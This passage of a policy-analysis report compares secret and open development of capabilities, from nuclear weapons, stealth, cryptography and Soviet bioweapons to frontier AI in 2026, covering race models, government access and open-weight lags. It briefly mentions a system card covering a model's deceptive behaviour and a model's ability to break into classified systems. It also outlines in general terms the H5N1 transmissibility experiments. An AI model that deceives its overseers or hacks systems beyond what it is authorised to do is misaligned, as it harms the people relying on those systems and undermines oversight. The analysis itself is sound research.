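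So the secret researchers had the idea three or four years earlier, much like GCHQ with public-key encryption, but their lead in working equipment was longer. Six years after Foy and Labeyrie's paper, astronomers were still learning from the Air Force how to build a laser system. The European Southern Observatory had been using adaptive optics with natural stars on a telescope in Chile since April 1990, but had only begun to develop a laser system.

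### Stealth: a Soviet theory and an American aircraft

The crucial idea behind stealth aircraft moved from open research into a secret programme. In *Method of Edge Waves in the Physical Theory of Diffraction*, published in Moscow, Ufimtsev (1962) worked out how radio waves scatter from edges. Engineers could already estimate the reflection from a smooth surface, but their estimates went wrong near edges. Ufimtsev's correction let designers predict how an aircraft would look on radar before it was built. Soviet officials let him publish because they saw no military use for the theory, according to *The Soviet Scientist Who Accidentally Gave America Stealth*, an article on the aviation website MiGFlug.

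A US Air Force office that studied foreign technology made an unclassified translation of the book in 1971. A few years later Denys Overholser, a radar specialist at Lockheed, read the translation and turned the equations into a computer program. The program could handle only flat panels, so the F-117 attack aircraft was given a faceted shape. Lockheed flew a secret prototype in December 1977, and the F-117 entered service in 1983. The government did not acknowledge the aircraft until November 1988.

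Ben Rich, who ran Lockheed's secret design office, called Ufimtsev's work "the Rosetta Stone breakthrough for stealth technology". Ufimtsev supplied a calculation that American engineers were missing, but he did not describe any aircraft, and the Americans had been trying to reduce radar reflections since the 1950s. Popular accounts that suggest the Soviet Union gave stealth away overstate what was in his book.

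American stealth work began with theory from a published book that anyone could read, but China's J-20, the first stealth fighter from outside the United States, entered service only around 2017, more than 30 years after the F-117. The collapse of the Soviet Union, the most likely competitor, accounts for part of this gap. Foreign engineers also had to learn skills that Ufimtsev's book did not cover, such as making radar-absorbing coatings and building panels that fit together almost perfectly. The gap is far longer than any lead in cryptography that can be dated.

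### Biology: a secret programme beside an open science

In 1972 the Soviet Union signed a treaty banning biological weapons. The next year it began setting up Biopreparat, an organisation that secretly developed such weapons while making vaccines and other civilian products. At its peak Biopreparat employed about 30,000 people at dozens of sites. Western governments knew little about it until October 1989, when Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of one of its institutes, defected to Britain. President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged the Soviet weapons programme in 1992.

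Biopreparat was partly an attempt to catch up with open science. In the early 1970s American researchers published ways to move genes between organisms, and the biochemist Yuri Ovchinnikov persuaded Soviet leaders that these had military uses. Soviet genetics was weak because the state had suppressed it for decades, so the new institutes relied heavily on foreign journals. Their staff became expert in subjects that open researchers avoided, such as growing germs by the ton, making them survive in the air and breeding strains that resist antibiotics. There is little sign that they understood the underlying biology better than scientists abroad. Open research was also much larger. The US National Institutes of Health alone spent about $7 billion in 1989, mostly on work that researchers would publish.

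At least one result later appeared in an open journal. In 1997 scientists at Obolensk, formerly one of Biopreparat's main sites, reported in *Vaccine* that they had added genes to anthrax and that the new strain could kill hamsters that had received the standard Russian vaccine. It is hard to say how many similar results remain secret, because Russia has not opened the military archives and much of what outsiders know comes from defectors, who had reasons to make their former work sound impressive.

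In 2011 biologists working in the open faced the same choice as the physicists of 1939. Ron Fouchier's group in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's in Wisconsin, both with American government money, had made H5N1 bird flu spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. H5N1 had killed more than half of the people known to have caught it, but it rarely passed between people. Fouchier's group put three mutations into the virus and then passed it from ferret to ferret until it picked up others that let it travel through the air. Kawaoka's group put a mutated H5N1 protein on the flu virus that had caused the 2009 pandemic. The two groups sent their papers to *Science* and *Nature* that August.

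In December a US advisory board on biosecurity asked the journals to leave out the methods and the exact mutations. It wanted officials to share these only with people who needed them, but no government had a system for deciding who those people were, and Fouchier had already described his work at a conference in Malta. In February 2012 experts at a World Health Organization meeting favoured publishing the papers in full, partly because people who monitor bird flu needed to know which mutations to look for. In March the board reviewed revised versions and voted unanimously to publish Kawaoka's paper and 12 to 6 to publish Fouchier's.

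The Dutch government insisted that Fouchier get an export licence before he sent his final manuscript to *Science*. He applied under protest and received it in April. His paper and Kawaoka's were both out by late June, about ten months after submission. Withholding results was easier for the physicists of 1940 than for the biosecurity board, because they acted before their results had left a few laboratories and because a world war had persuaded almost everyone involved that publishing was dangerous.

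### What 11,000 secrecy orders did to inventions

*The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation* (Gross, 2022) uses the Second World War as something close to an experiment on how much secrecy usually slows down outsiders, which individual cases can't show. From July 1940 the US Patent Office could issue secrecy orders like the one Davida received in 1978, and it issued about 11,200, covering roughly one application in 25. At the height of the war they covered more than half the applications in fields such as radar, cryptography and synthetic rubber. On 30 November 1945 the government cancelled most of the orders still in force, and by the end of the year fewer than 800 remained, mainly on nuclear inventions.

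Officials picked the important patents to keep secret, so comparing them directly with ordinary patents would mislead. The average patent received 4.6 later citations, and a secret one received about 2.6 more than others from the same field and year. Gross therefore relied on the mass cancellation. An inventor who applied in 1941 might have had to stay silent for four years, but one who applied in 1945 for only a few months. If secrecy does damage, the early secret patents should do worse than the late ones, relative to ordinary patents of the same age and type. He identified 6,353 patents that had once been secret, and as a check he used 13,131 that officials had considered for secrecy but not made secret.

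Among inventors without government research contracts, secret patents from 1945 were nearly 15% more likely to receive at least one later citation than those from 1940. The 13,131 patents in the check group did not show this pattern. Neither did the secret patents of government contractors, who could ask for permission to show their inventions to military suppliers. Most of the missing citations would have come from patents filed three or four years after the secret one. After that the difference faded, so the orders apparently delayed follow-up work but did not cause the inventions to be permanently forgotten. The Patent Office only began printing citations in 1947, so some of the earliest follow-up work is missing from the data.

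The orders also hurt firms, especially small ones without a government customer. Firms that received many orders in a field were more likely to stop patenting in it, and the effect lasted until at least 1960. Almost no new chemical terms from secret patents appeared in Du Pont's 1944 and 1946 product catalogues, whereas about 10% of comparable terms from other patents did.

But secrecy did keep the inventions out of print. Gross followed 1,143 word stems that first appeared in patent titles during the war. Those from secret patents became much more common in other patents and in books from 1945, when the orders ended. This is good evidence that inventors and publishers obeyed, though it can't show that foreign governments lacked the technology. Germany, for example, had developed its own radar. Gross also left out the Manhattan Project's patents, because most stayed secret after 1945, so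 the study doesn't cover the best-known case of spies evading the rules.

### Is AI like nuclear weapons?

Gibbons (2026), in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, argues that nuclear comparisons are misdirecting AI policy. These comparisons are common. In 2024 a commission set up by the US Congress proposed a Manhattan Project for AI, and others want an AI version of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites.

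One of Gibbons's objections is about who controls the danger. Only the president can order an American nuclear launch. The head of an AI company can also make a decision that may end up harming millions of people, but the harm comes later, when people misuse the released model. She quotes two experts who argue that the nuclear world has nothing comparable to releasing a powerful tool that the public can use and improve. She does find the comparison helpful in one respect, because it draws attention to the danger of giving one person so much responsibility.

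Other critics object on different grounds. An article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2024) stresses that limiting the spread of AI is far harder because tens of firms in many countries are developing it. The historian Tooze (2026), in *Chartbook 477 Against historic normalization*, suspects that people choose such analogies for comfort, since everyone knows that the nuclear arms race of the Cold War ended without a nuclear war.

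Hatz has a good reply to the first two objections. She reviewed 43 works that draw on nuclear history for lessons about AI, and found that many of them do not depend on the two technologies being alike. Some use nuclear history to identify what would fail for AI, so differences are as useful to them as similarities. For instance, inspectors can track uranium, but software is much harder to monitor, so several authors propose tracking AI chips instead. One of these works admits that chips are harder to detect than uranium because they are not radioactive, and that controlling them does nothing about model weights that are already public.

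Her reply doesn't really answer Tooze, since a researcher can still pick the historical cases that ended well. But it helps with the question of who will have a capability first. Model weights are much easier to steal than a plutonium plant, so the nuclear record is a better guide to how long rivals will need to build their own model than to how long a developer can keep its model to itself.

### The four cases compared

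The times in the table refer to different events, because an idea, a working device and public knowledge of a programme often crossed between secret and open research years apart.

| Field | Who had it first | How it crossed over | How long that took | Why |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | Open researchers discovered fission in 1938; the United States secretly built a bomb by 1945 | Spies took the design, and the Soviet Union built its own plants | About 4 years from the first American test to the first Soviet one | The ideas leaked quickly, but producing plutonium took years |
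| Laser guide stars | Secret American researchers, in 1981–82 | French astronomers had the same idea in 1985; the US government declassified its work in 1991 | 3 to 4 years for the idea, nearly 8 for the first experimental results | Astronomers had the same problem as the military, but less equipment |
| Stealth aircraft | A Soviet physicist published the theory in 1962; Lockheed secretly flew a prototype in 1977 | The US Air Force translated the Soviet book | 9 years to the translation; over 30 from the F-117's entry into service to that of a foreign stealth fighter | Soviet officials overlooked the theory, and applying it took long experience in manufacturing |
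| Biology | Open researchers, for methods of moving genes; Biopreparat, for some ways of making weapons | Soviet scientists read foreign journals; a defector exposed Biopreparat | A few years at most for the methods, 16 for the programme's existence | Open science was far larger, and Biopreparat had a civilian cover |

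## What decides whether a capability appears in secret or in the open?

Eight conditions account for most of the differences between the historical cases, but each has at least one clear exception.

### Eight conditions

Whoever pays for the scarcest input can usually decide whether anyone publishes the result. Only a government could afford the plants that made uranium-235 and plutonium, so the first bomb was a state secret. But the US government also funded the research that led to RSA, through a grant the NSA had approved, and RSA's inventors published the algorithm anyway.

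Civilian demand gives researchers outside secret programmes a reason to work on the same problems, and customers to fund them. Astronomers wanted sharp images as much as the Air Force did, and they had the idea of a laser guide star within four years of the military. Airlines don't need to hide from radar, and foreign air forces took more than 30 years to field a stealth fighter. The hydrogen bomb is an exception, because a journalist and several amateurs worked out its main principle even though it has no civilian use.

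The number of able people outside a secret programme matters because any of them might find the same result. Open biology was so much larger than Biopreparat that the Soviet programme had to learn its basic methods from foreign journals. But having many people outside doesn't guarantee a quick discovery. Anyone could study DES from 1977, yet open researchers took until 1990 to work out the attack its designers had known about.

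A secret programme is also harder to hide if outsiders can see its inputs. Flerov inferred the American bomb project solely from the absence of papers by leading physicists. Yet Biopreparat hid some 30,000 staff for 16 years, because its institutes also made vaccines. An innocent explanation for the inputs may therefore protect a secret better than keeping the project small.

Ease of copying affects how far a secret spreads after a leak much more than whether it leaks. If a result is easy to copy, a single leak can end the lead. Criminals and rival states could use the NSA's EternalBlue as soon as the Shadow Brokers had published it. But Cocks's short note stayed secret for 24 years, even though anyone at GCHQ could have copied it in minutes.

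Unwritten skill protects a lead even after the ideas are public. Astronomers who had independently thought of laser guide stars still had to learn from the Air Force how to build them. But the three young physicists of the Nth Country Experiment designed a bomb with no experience of weapons work, though they never had to build it.

Some capabilities become public the first time anyone uses them, as the atomic bomb did at Hiroshima. Others can stay secret while in use. The F-117 was in service for five years before the US government acknowledged it, and a code-breaker can read messages for decades without the sender noticing.

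Finally, an agency has a reason to disclose a weakness if its own side needs protection from it. The NSA repaired SHA soon after finding a flaw in it, because the US government was using the standard. Americans used Windows too, but the people who would have gained from disclosure had no say in the decision, and the NSA kept the flaw behind EternalBlue secret for more than five years.

### The one-way flow

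A secret organisation can read everything that open researchers publish without publishing anything itself. Suppose an agency has 100 researchers, the open field has 1,000, and all of them are equally likely to have any given idea first. The agency will be first with about one idea in 11, and it can read about the other ten. It will therefore always know at least as much as the open field, while doing less than a tenth of the research. This is probably why small agencies so often had leads, and why a lead in one subject is weak evidence of their general ability.

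Several things weaken this advantage in practice. The need-to-know rule divides secret work into compartments, so even a researcher with every clearance may not hear about a useful result from a nearby office. Few people can review the work, too. When Williamson came to doubt the whole theory of non-secret encryption, he could not ask outside number theorists whether he was right.

Secrecy also makes recruitment harder. Bostrom (2017), in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development*, argued that AI researchers prefer employers who let them publish, and that this matters most to talented young people, who have the most to gain from showing what they can do. Adleman refused NSA money for a similar reason. High pay can make up for limits on publishing, as the large AI companies have found since they became more secretive.

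A secret organisation also has no market for its results. GCHQ had no customers paying it to turn a slow method into a fast product, whereas companies that sold encryption had to make it work on ordinary computers. An agency can work out a method years before such companies do and still end up buying its equipment from them.

The flow of ideas also depends on open researchers continuing to publish. According to Chatham House, open-source approaches still seemed to be gaining influence in 2017, when Google engineers shared the Transformer, the network design behind today's language models. Since then, the leading companies have published much less about their best models. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) predicts that the AI race will encourage more secrecy. Companies can now read open work and publish little in return, much as the NSA did, and an agency that wants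 their methods has to buy them, hire the staff or demand access.

### How long before outsiders find the same thing?

In a simple model, outsiders have the same probability p of finding a secret result each year, so the average lead is 1/p years. The lead was about 3.4 years for public-key encryption (counting from Cocks to RSA), 16 for differential cryptanalysis and 3 for the SHA flaw. The average is 7.5 years, so p is about 0.13. At that rate, outsiders would find half of all secrets within five years, and about 6% would remain undiscovered after 20.

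This is only an illustration. With three cases, the usual margin of error allows an average lead of 3 to 36 years. If Ellis's lead over Diffie and Hellman replaces Cocks's lead over RSA, the average rises to about 8.5 years. The sample leaves out secrets that outsiders haven't found yet, which makes p look too high. The SHA case also makes p look too high, because outsiders could tell from the published repair where to look.

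Software flaws provide a larger sample. *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (Ablon and Bogart, 2017), a RAND Corporation study, analysed more than 200 programs that exploited flaws unknown to the software's makers. These programs lasted 6.9 years on average before the flaw became public. A quarter lasted less than about 1.5 years, and a quarter more than 9.5. If the chance of a flaw becoming public were the same every year and the average were still 6.9 years, those figures would be 2 and 9.6 years, so that model fits the long-lived flaws well and the short-lived ones less well.

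However, the same study found that outsiders typically discovered only about 5.7% of a stockpile within a year. At a constant rate, that would mean an average life of over 17 years. Harvard's Belfer Center reported a rate of 15% to 20% for a different set of flaws, which would mean an average life of five to seven years. The estimate depends heavily on which flaws researchers count and over what period.

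The chance of discovery also changes over time, because new tools or ideas can make a discovery easier for everyone at once. *Vulnerability Rediscovery* (2017) gives the example of Heartbleed, a serious flaw in widely used encryption software. Nobody reported it for just over two years, and then a Google researcher and a Finnish security firm found it within days of each other.

AI may now be doing this for software flaws in general. *SoK* (Lbath, Suri and colleagues, 2026) compared a decade of public records and found that severe bugs at least ten years old turned up 6 to 11 times as often in 2026 as in 2025. Only 2% to 3% of the 2026 records credit an AI system, so other causes may have contributed, but AI agents had by then shown that they could find such bugs without help. An agency that used the RAND data to estimate how long its flaws would stay secret would now be much too optimistic.

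The model fails where a lead depends on capital, because it measures the time until outsiders have the idea. In cryptography, they could use the idea almost immediately. The Soviet Union had descriptions of the plutonium bomb in 1945, so the model would put the end of the American lead four years too early. A group that can't afford the plant never catches up, however good its physicists are. A value of p taken from cryptography could help estimate how long an AI company can keep a training method to itself, but not how long it will have the best model.

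### Bostrom on openness in AI

Bostrom's paper examines whether openness in AI development would be good for the world. He distinguishes openness about science and code from openness about safety methods, capabilities and goals. He expects most openness to be beneficial in the short term because it lets more people use what already exists. He worries most about the last stage of a race to build superintelligent AI, meaning AI far more capable than people.

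If everyone has the same algorithms, developers differ mainly in their computing power and data, so more of them will be close to the front. If making a finished AI safe takes another six months, a developer with a two-year lead can do that work, but one with a two-month lead would have to let a less careful rival overtake it. A short lead creates the same problem if the safe version runs a hundred times slower than the unsafe one. With many competitors, at least one is likely to go ahead without the precautions.

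Openness can also make AI safer. Developers can more easily fool themselves about safety than about capability, because a weak system soon fails at its task but a dangerous one may seem fine. Outsiders can correct that bias, and they have less to gain from an early launch. Bostrom therefore favours sharing safety methods and letting outsiders help with safety work, but he thinks openness about code and science probably increases the danger in the final stage.

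This argument depends on the leader using its lead for safety. If a company is a year ahead and spends that year building something still more powerful, the world gets the disadvantages of secrecy without the benefit. Bostrom shows that a close race removes the option of slowing down, but a company with a comfortable lead might also choose not to slow down, for reasons other than competition.

He also argues that secrecy strongly favours big groups, because each group has to find every key idea itself. Suppose a lone researcher has a 9.5% chance of finding any one idea in a given period. Ten researchers working together then have a 63% chance, which is 6.6 times as high. If the AI needs three such ideas, the group is almost 300 times (6.6³) as likely as the individual to find them all. If everyone shares their ideas and only the last one is missing, the group's advantage falls to about tenfold.

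Openness helps small groups if ideas are the bottleneck, but if computing power is, it helps whoever has the most chips, usually a large company or a state. Today's frontier models cost so much that publishing a training method would probably mainly help other rich developers.

If developers disclose what their systems can do, a government can see when and where to step in and take over, but if they also publish their code, there is less for any one government to seize because groups in many countries will have it.

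Bostrom mentions that developers could get some of the benefits of openness without its main drawback by publishing early and stopping when the technology becomes dangerous. The leading companies have roughly done this, probably more for commercial reasons than for safety. But a promise to share means little if the developer can withdraw it just when the technology becomes valuable.

*Safety Not Guaranteed*, a later model of races between states, partly supports his worry about close competition. When the rivals are moderately hostile, the state that is behind uses a risky technology only if it catches up, so helping it catch up adds to the danger. Between bitter enemies, helping it can reduce the danger, because a state that is far behind may take the risk out of desperation.

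### Can knowing a rival's progress raise the risk?

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, turned the argument about close races into mathematics. Their model works as follows.

1. Each team has a level of AI-building ability, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum, µ.
2. It chooses a level of safety between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety).
3. Its score is its ability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score builds the AI first.
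4. The winner's level of safety is the chance that its AI works as intended. Otherwise there is a disaster for everyone.
5. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e measures enmity. If e is 1, losing is as bad as a disaster.

With two teams, e = 1 and µ = 2, the risk of disaster is zero if neither team knows anyone's ability, including its own, because cutting safety has no net benefit and both teams take full precautions. If each team knows only its own ability, weaker teams cut safety and the risk is 33%.

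If both teams know everything, the chance of disaster is 42%. A team that leads by 0.3 can then set its safety level no higher than 0.3, because otherwise a rival that took no precautions would overtake it. A safety level of 0.3 leaves a 70% chance of disaster. Close races are more dangerous, and in this version both teams know when the race is close.

The result does not always hold. With milder enmity (e = 0.5) and less variation in ability (µ = 1), the chance of disaster is 56% when teams know only their own ability and 42% when they know everything, so here openness about progress makes the race safer. Secrecy also can't produce the safest case, where nobody knows anything, because a secret programme still knows its own ability. At best, secrecy lowers the risk in the first example from 42% to 33%. The number of teams matters more. With five teams instead of two, the risk in that example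 is 60% even when nobody knows anything.

The model also assumes that the best score always wins, that safety always reduces speed and that only the winner can cause a disaster. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, relaxed the first assumption by letting luck affect who wins. They found that public knowledge of abilities is riskier than private knowledge only when a small lead is nearly enough to win. In their main example, where ability ranges from 0 to 1.44, the switch comes when a state leading by 0.1 wins about 65% of the time. When luck matters more than that, public knowledge is safer, because states that can see they are far apart compete less hard.

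History includes examples of both effects. The Soviet Union publicly launched the first satellite in October 1957, and the United States hurried to launch its own within four months. In the missile race of the same years, the harm came from ignorance. Khrushchev boasted about mass-producing missiles, and the US Air Force expected the Soviet Union to have hundreds by 1959. By 1961 it had four, while the United States had 40.

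*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) also provides some experimental evidence. It analysed the choices of 338 people who played a race game in pairs. In each round, a safe choice moved a player forward one step and an unsafe choice moved them one and a half. The unsafe choice also raised the player's own risk of a setback if they won, to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%.

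Players made about as many unsafe choices with a 60% maximum as with 90%, so the researchers' main prediction failed. The rival did seem to matter, because players were more likely to choose the unsafe option after their rival had done so and when they were behind. The researchers had not planned these comparisons in advance, and the players were not running AI companies. Still, this is what one would expect if news of a rival's progress makes people less careful.

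### How AI scores

The table applies the eight conditions to frontier AI.

| Condition | Frontier AI in 2026 | Setting it favours |
|---|---|---|
| Who pays for the scarcest input | Mostly private companies, which buy the chips | Company-internal |
| Civilian demand | Enormous | Companies, with some release |
| Able people outside the state | Many, mostly in companies and universities | Companies and the open community |
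| Visibility of inputs | Data centres are conspicuous, but their purpose isn't | Any; a project's existence is harder to hide than its results |
| Ease of copying | Very easy for weights, expensive for training from scratch | Open, after a leak or release |
| Unwritten skill | Considerable, but staff change employers | Companies |
| Whether use reveals the capability | Yes if customers use the model, no if only staff do | Company-internal or state |
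| Whether defenders gain from disclosure | Often, if they get it before attackers | Restricted release |

Most of these conditions favour companies over a secret state programme. The 2016 blog post *Transparent AGI*, by a developer of the open-source AI project OpenCog, already described big technology companies as far ahead of secret government laboratories. It is harder to say how much of their work the companies will make public, because some conditions encourage disclosure and others discourage it.

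Civilian demand gives a company a reason to sell its best model, but selling access lets rivals distil it, so the company may gain more by keeping the model for its own research. The high cost of training protects a developer's lead, but a thief who copies the weights could end that lead in an afternoon.

How easily ideas leak depends on what kind of technology powerful AI turns out to be. *Transparent AGI* argues that a small group could keep a single decisive trick to itself, but that the ideas behind a system needing years of gradual improvement would leak as staff came and went. Bergal observed in 2020 that smaller teams were reproducing impressive results with far fewer resources than the leaders had used. Rivals can therefore probably erode a lead built from many small improvements more easily than one built on a secret nobody else suspects, though they still need enough chips to use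 what they learn.

Disclosure helps defenders only if they can act on it in time. A model that finds software flaws lets them repair their systems before attackers strike, which is a good reason to give them access first. But Lbath and colleagues found that open-weight models trail the best closed ones by about eight months on security tests, so defenders who need a year to install repairs will still be exposed.

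AI could also change one of these conditions, the number of able people outside an agency. In cryptography, that number did not depend on money for machines. If AI systems do a growing share of research, a developer with more chips in effect has more researchers, and independent rediscovery starts to depend on capital too. Small open groups would then lose much of the advantage that let Merkle match GCHQ while still a student.

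## Who holds the AI frontier today?

As of December 2026, a few American companies have the most capable AI models that outsiders know of, and they sometimes use a better model for months before releasing it. The US government is mostly a customer of these companies, and its spy agencies seem to have gotten access to the newest models later than the public. Most of the best models that anyone can download come from Chinese companies, and these trail the best models on sale by roughly three to seven months.

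### What companies keep to themselves

The best-documented gap between internal use and release is for Anthropic's Mythos Preview. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), early signs in training worried the company, so it spent 24 hours checking the model's behaviour before letting staff use it widely, which it had never done before. Staff got an early version on 24 February 2026. Anthropic announced the model six weeks later, on 7 April, but gave only a few partners access because the model could find and exploit unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers. Anthropic's safety policy did not require this restriction.

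The public first got access to a Mythos-level model on 9 June, when Anthropic released Fable 5 (Axios, *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use*, 2026). Anthropic's staff had got access to one 15 weeks earlier.

When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, it was already using a model that it described as more capable, according to Kanchwala's *OpenAI Claims 'Internal AI Model' Just Cracked A $1 Million Math Mystery*. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* nevertheless calls Astra "the world's most intelligent and aligned model". A day or two before the launch, the company had set the stronger model to work on the Millennium Prize problems, a list of famous unsolved questions in mathematics. On 5 September, after 88 hours, that model's agents finished a proof that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, can break down. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize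 Problem* (2026) credits the proof to "an internal OpenAI system".

About 10,000 agents worked on the problems in parallel, so the proof might be due more to computing power than to a better model. OpenAI's later results make that less likely. On 6 October it published many more proofs from an internal frontier model. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* reports that the average result took computing equivalent to roughly three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, the company's premium service. Many customers could buy that much computing, but not access to the model.

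OpenAI was still preparing to release the model at that point. On 17 November it launched GPT-6.2 Astra, which *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* presents as OpenAI's new frontier model. The public waited about 11 weeks if this is the model that did the mathematics, and longer if it isn't.

People outside OpenAI were close to the same result. Willison (2026), in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*, recounts that Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic had worked on related problems for almost a year, with a lot of help from Claude and GPT-5.6 Sol, and had a breakthrough on 15 August. OpenAI says it began its own effort after hearing rumours that somebody had solved two Millennium problems. A rumour that something is possible can therefore be enough to make a rival start work on it, as physicists feared in 1939. Buckmaster also asked OpenAI whether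 it had trained the model on the drafts he had typed into its coding tool. He says the company told him that the model did not look up user data, but left his question about training unanswered. Even if OpenAI never used the drafts, researchers who rely on a rival's AI system are in a much weaker position than Merkle, who worked out public-key cryptography on his own.

### Publishing results without methods

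The leading companies now publish far less about how they build their models than they used to. In its 2020 paper on GPT-3, OpenAI disclosed the model's size, 175 billion parameters, and the proportions of web pages, books and Wikipedia in its training data. In its 2023 report on GPT-4, it disclosed neither these details nor the amount of computing used for training, citing competition and safety.

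The leading AI companies have become more open about how their models behave. Anthropic's document on Mythos Preview is about 245 pages long and covers hacking tests, deceptive behaviour and an assessment by a psychiatrist. Only about a page covers training data and process. It describes the data as a proprietary mix of public internet pages, public and private datasets, and text from other models, a description that wouldn't help a rival much.

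OpenAI similarly published mathematical proofs, many in a form a computer can check, along with ten summaries of its model's reasoning and statistics on how many problems the model had attempted. Mathematicians can therefore verify the results without learning how to train a model that finds them. But rivals learn that such a model exists and roughly how much computing a proof takes.

### Governments as customers

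The US military's classified-network agreements of 1 May 2026 are with eight companies: the chipmaker NVIDIA, the cloud providers Amazon Web Services, Microsoft and Oracle, and the model developers Google, OpenAI, Reflection and SpaceX, which has absorbed xAI. The War Department's *Classified Networks AI Agreements* says the aims are to combine data, understand situations and help soldiers make decisions, and that more than 1.3 million of the department's staff had used its official AI platform within five months. In July, Senator Warren's office complained in its *Letter to DoD re AI contracts* (2026) that the department had told Congress and the public little about its use of these tools.

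Anthropic is missing from the list. It had refused to drop its restrictions on some military uses, and the Pentagon had designated it a supply-chain risk. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported in April that the NSA used its model anyway. A few weeks later Jim Himes, the senior Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee, said it would be "insane" for the NSA not to have the most capable hacking tools (Defense One's *‘It would be insane’ for spy agencies to lack early access* (2026)).

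On 5 June President Trump signed National Security Presidential Memorandum 11 (NSPM-11), *Artificial Intelligence in the National Security Enterprise* (White House, 2026). It gives defence and intelligence agencies 120 days to change their buying rules so that staff quickly get the most advanced models from several suppliers. The stated purpose is to close "the capability gap between what is available to the public" and what national-security staff have. This implies that the public has the better models, though the memorandum doesn't say so directly, because buying commercial models faster couldn't otherwise close the gap.

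The memorandum also orders a plan, due within 90 days, for giving these agencies enough computing power. The plan should include high-security computing centres for "next-generation AI systems operating at scale", if Congress pays for them. Such centres could run a company's model on secret data, and large enough ones could also train a secret model. Agencies must generally adapt commercial or open-source AI, but they may develop their own where security or the mission makes a commercial product unsuitable. The memorandum also has a classified annex, so its public text may not show everything the government plans.

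In August the NSA's deputy director, Tim Kosiba, told a conference, "We want access to all the models". Defense One's *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (2026) points out that access could mean using a model through the company's service, running a copy on government computers, or using it to test the security of classified networks. Kosiba did not disclose which models the agency uses or whether any company had given it an unreleased model.

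### Is there a hidden state lead?

These agencies' shortage of chips is the best evidence against a hidden lead. In May the New York Times reported that the White House had approved a secret $9 billion request for chips for the spy agencies (also run in The Philadelphia Inquirer as *White House approves $9B for spy agencies to catch up on AI*, 2026). The CIA and the NSA had trouble even testing the newest versions of ChatGPT on secret material, because those versions needed NVIDIA's Grace Blackwell chips and the classified networks didn't have enough of them. Even with the money, the agencies would have to wait for new data centres, because companies can't quickly convert ordinary ones to classified work.

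This request was secret, like the NSA's leaked quantum budget, so officials had little reason to use it to make the agencies look weak to outsiders. If an agency had secretly been running a better model than ChatGPT, it would presumably have had the chips to run ChatGPT.

The NSA's experience with Mythos also suggests that the agency had no equal model of its own. Senator Mark Warner said the NSA's director told him that Mythos had broken into almost all of the agency's classified systems, "not in weeks, but in hours", according to Defense One (2026). This is second-hand, and Warner didn't explain how the tests worked. But if the NSA had already had a hacking model as good as Mythos, it would probably have tried it on its own systems and repaired them. In June parts of the agency lost access to Mythos 5 because of a dispute over export controls. Losing access would matter little to an agency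 with an equal model. The NSA also had about six Anthropic engineers on site to help it use Mythos, according to a Financial Times report summarised by the Small Wars Journal (2026).

A state agency could still have some kinds of lead. The officials who described the chip shortage may not know about a small programme with its own computers, since the need-to-know rule limits who is told about such programmes. An agency could also be ahead in a narrow field, such as breaking a particular cipher, without having a good general model. Kosiba said that the NSA had used AI in various forms for decades. The agency can also combine a commercial model with intercepted messages that no company has, and the result may be better at some tasks than anything on sale.

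The evidence is also almost entirely American. There have been no comparable leaks about Chinese intelligence agencies' AI, so outsiders know much less about it. China's supply of chips puts some limit on what it could be hiding. About 10% of the world's AI computing power delivered since 2022 has gone to China and 72% to the United States, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, a newsletter from the research group Epoch AI.

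### How far behind are open-weight models?

On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model was about three months behind the best model on sale, according to *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026).

1. He takes a model's score on an index that the testing firm Artificial Analysis designed for comparing models over time.
2. He finds the first day on which the public could use a proprietary model with at least that score.
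3. He counts the days from then until the open model's weights came out, or until today.

Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had the highest score, 368. Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, scored 337. Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level 64 days before Moonshot released Kimi's weights on 4 November. The gap grows by a day every day until a better open model appears, and by 3 December it was 93 days. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, scored 323 and was 177 days behind.

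The lag has no obvious trend. It was 71 days at release for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B in 2024, 130 for DeepSeek-R1 in early 2025 and 95 for Kimi K3 in 2026.

Epoch AI makes a similar comparison for hacking skills in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Barry), using a cybersecurity version of its model capability index. The best open-weight model on that index, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, matched the score that the best closed models had reached six to seven months earlier.

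Government testers in two countries examined its predecessor, GLM-5.2. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested models on 70 short hacking tasks and a simulated attack on a company network. The attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 matched a four-month-old model on the short tasks, but on the network it got only as far as one nearly seven months old. The American testing centre, CAISI, compared GLM-5.2 with older closed models on hacking and general ability. *How far behind are open models?* covers 17 tests, eight of which use private questions.

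| Estimate | What it compares | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka, December 2026 | General ability of Kimi K3.1 Pro | 93 days |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General ability, average since January | 4 months |
| CAISI, on GLM-5.2 | General ability | About 6 months |
| CAISI, on GLM-5.2 | Hacking | About 4 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Hacking | 4 to 7 months |
| Barry, October 2026 | Hacking, GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |
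| *How far behind are open models?* | General ability on public tests | 4 to 6 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | General ability on private tests | 8 to 10 months |

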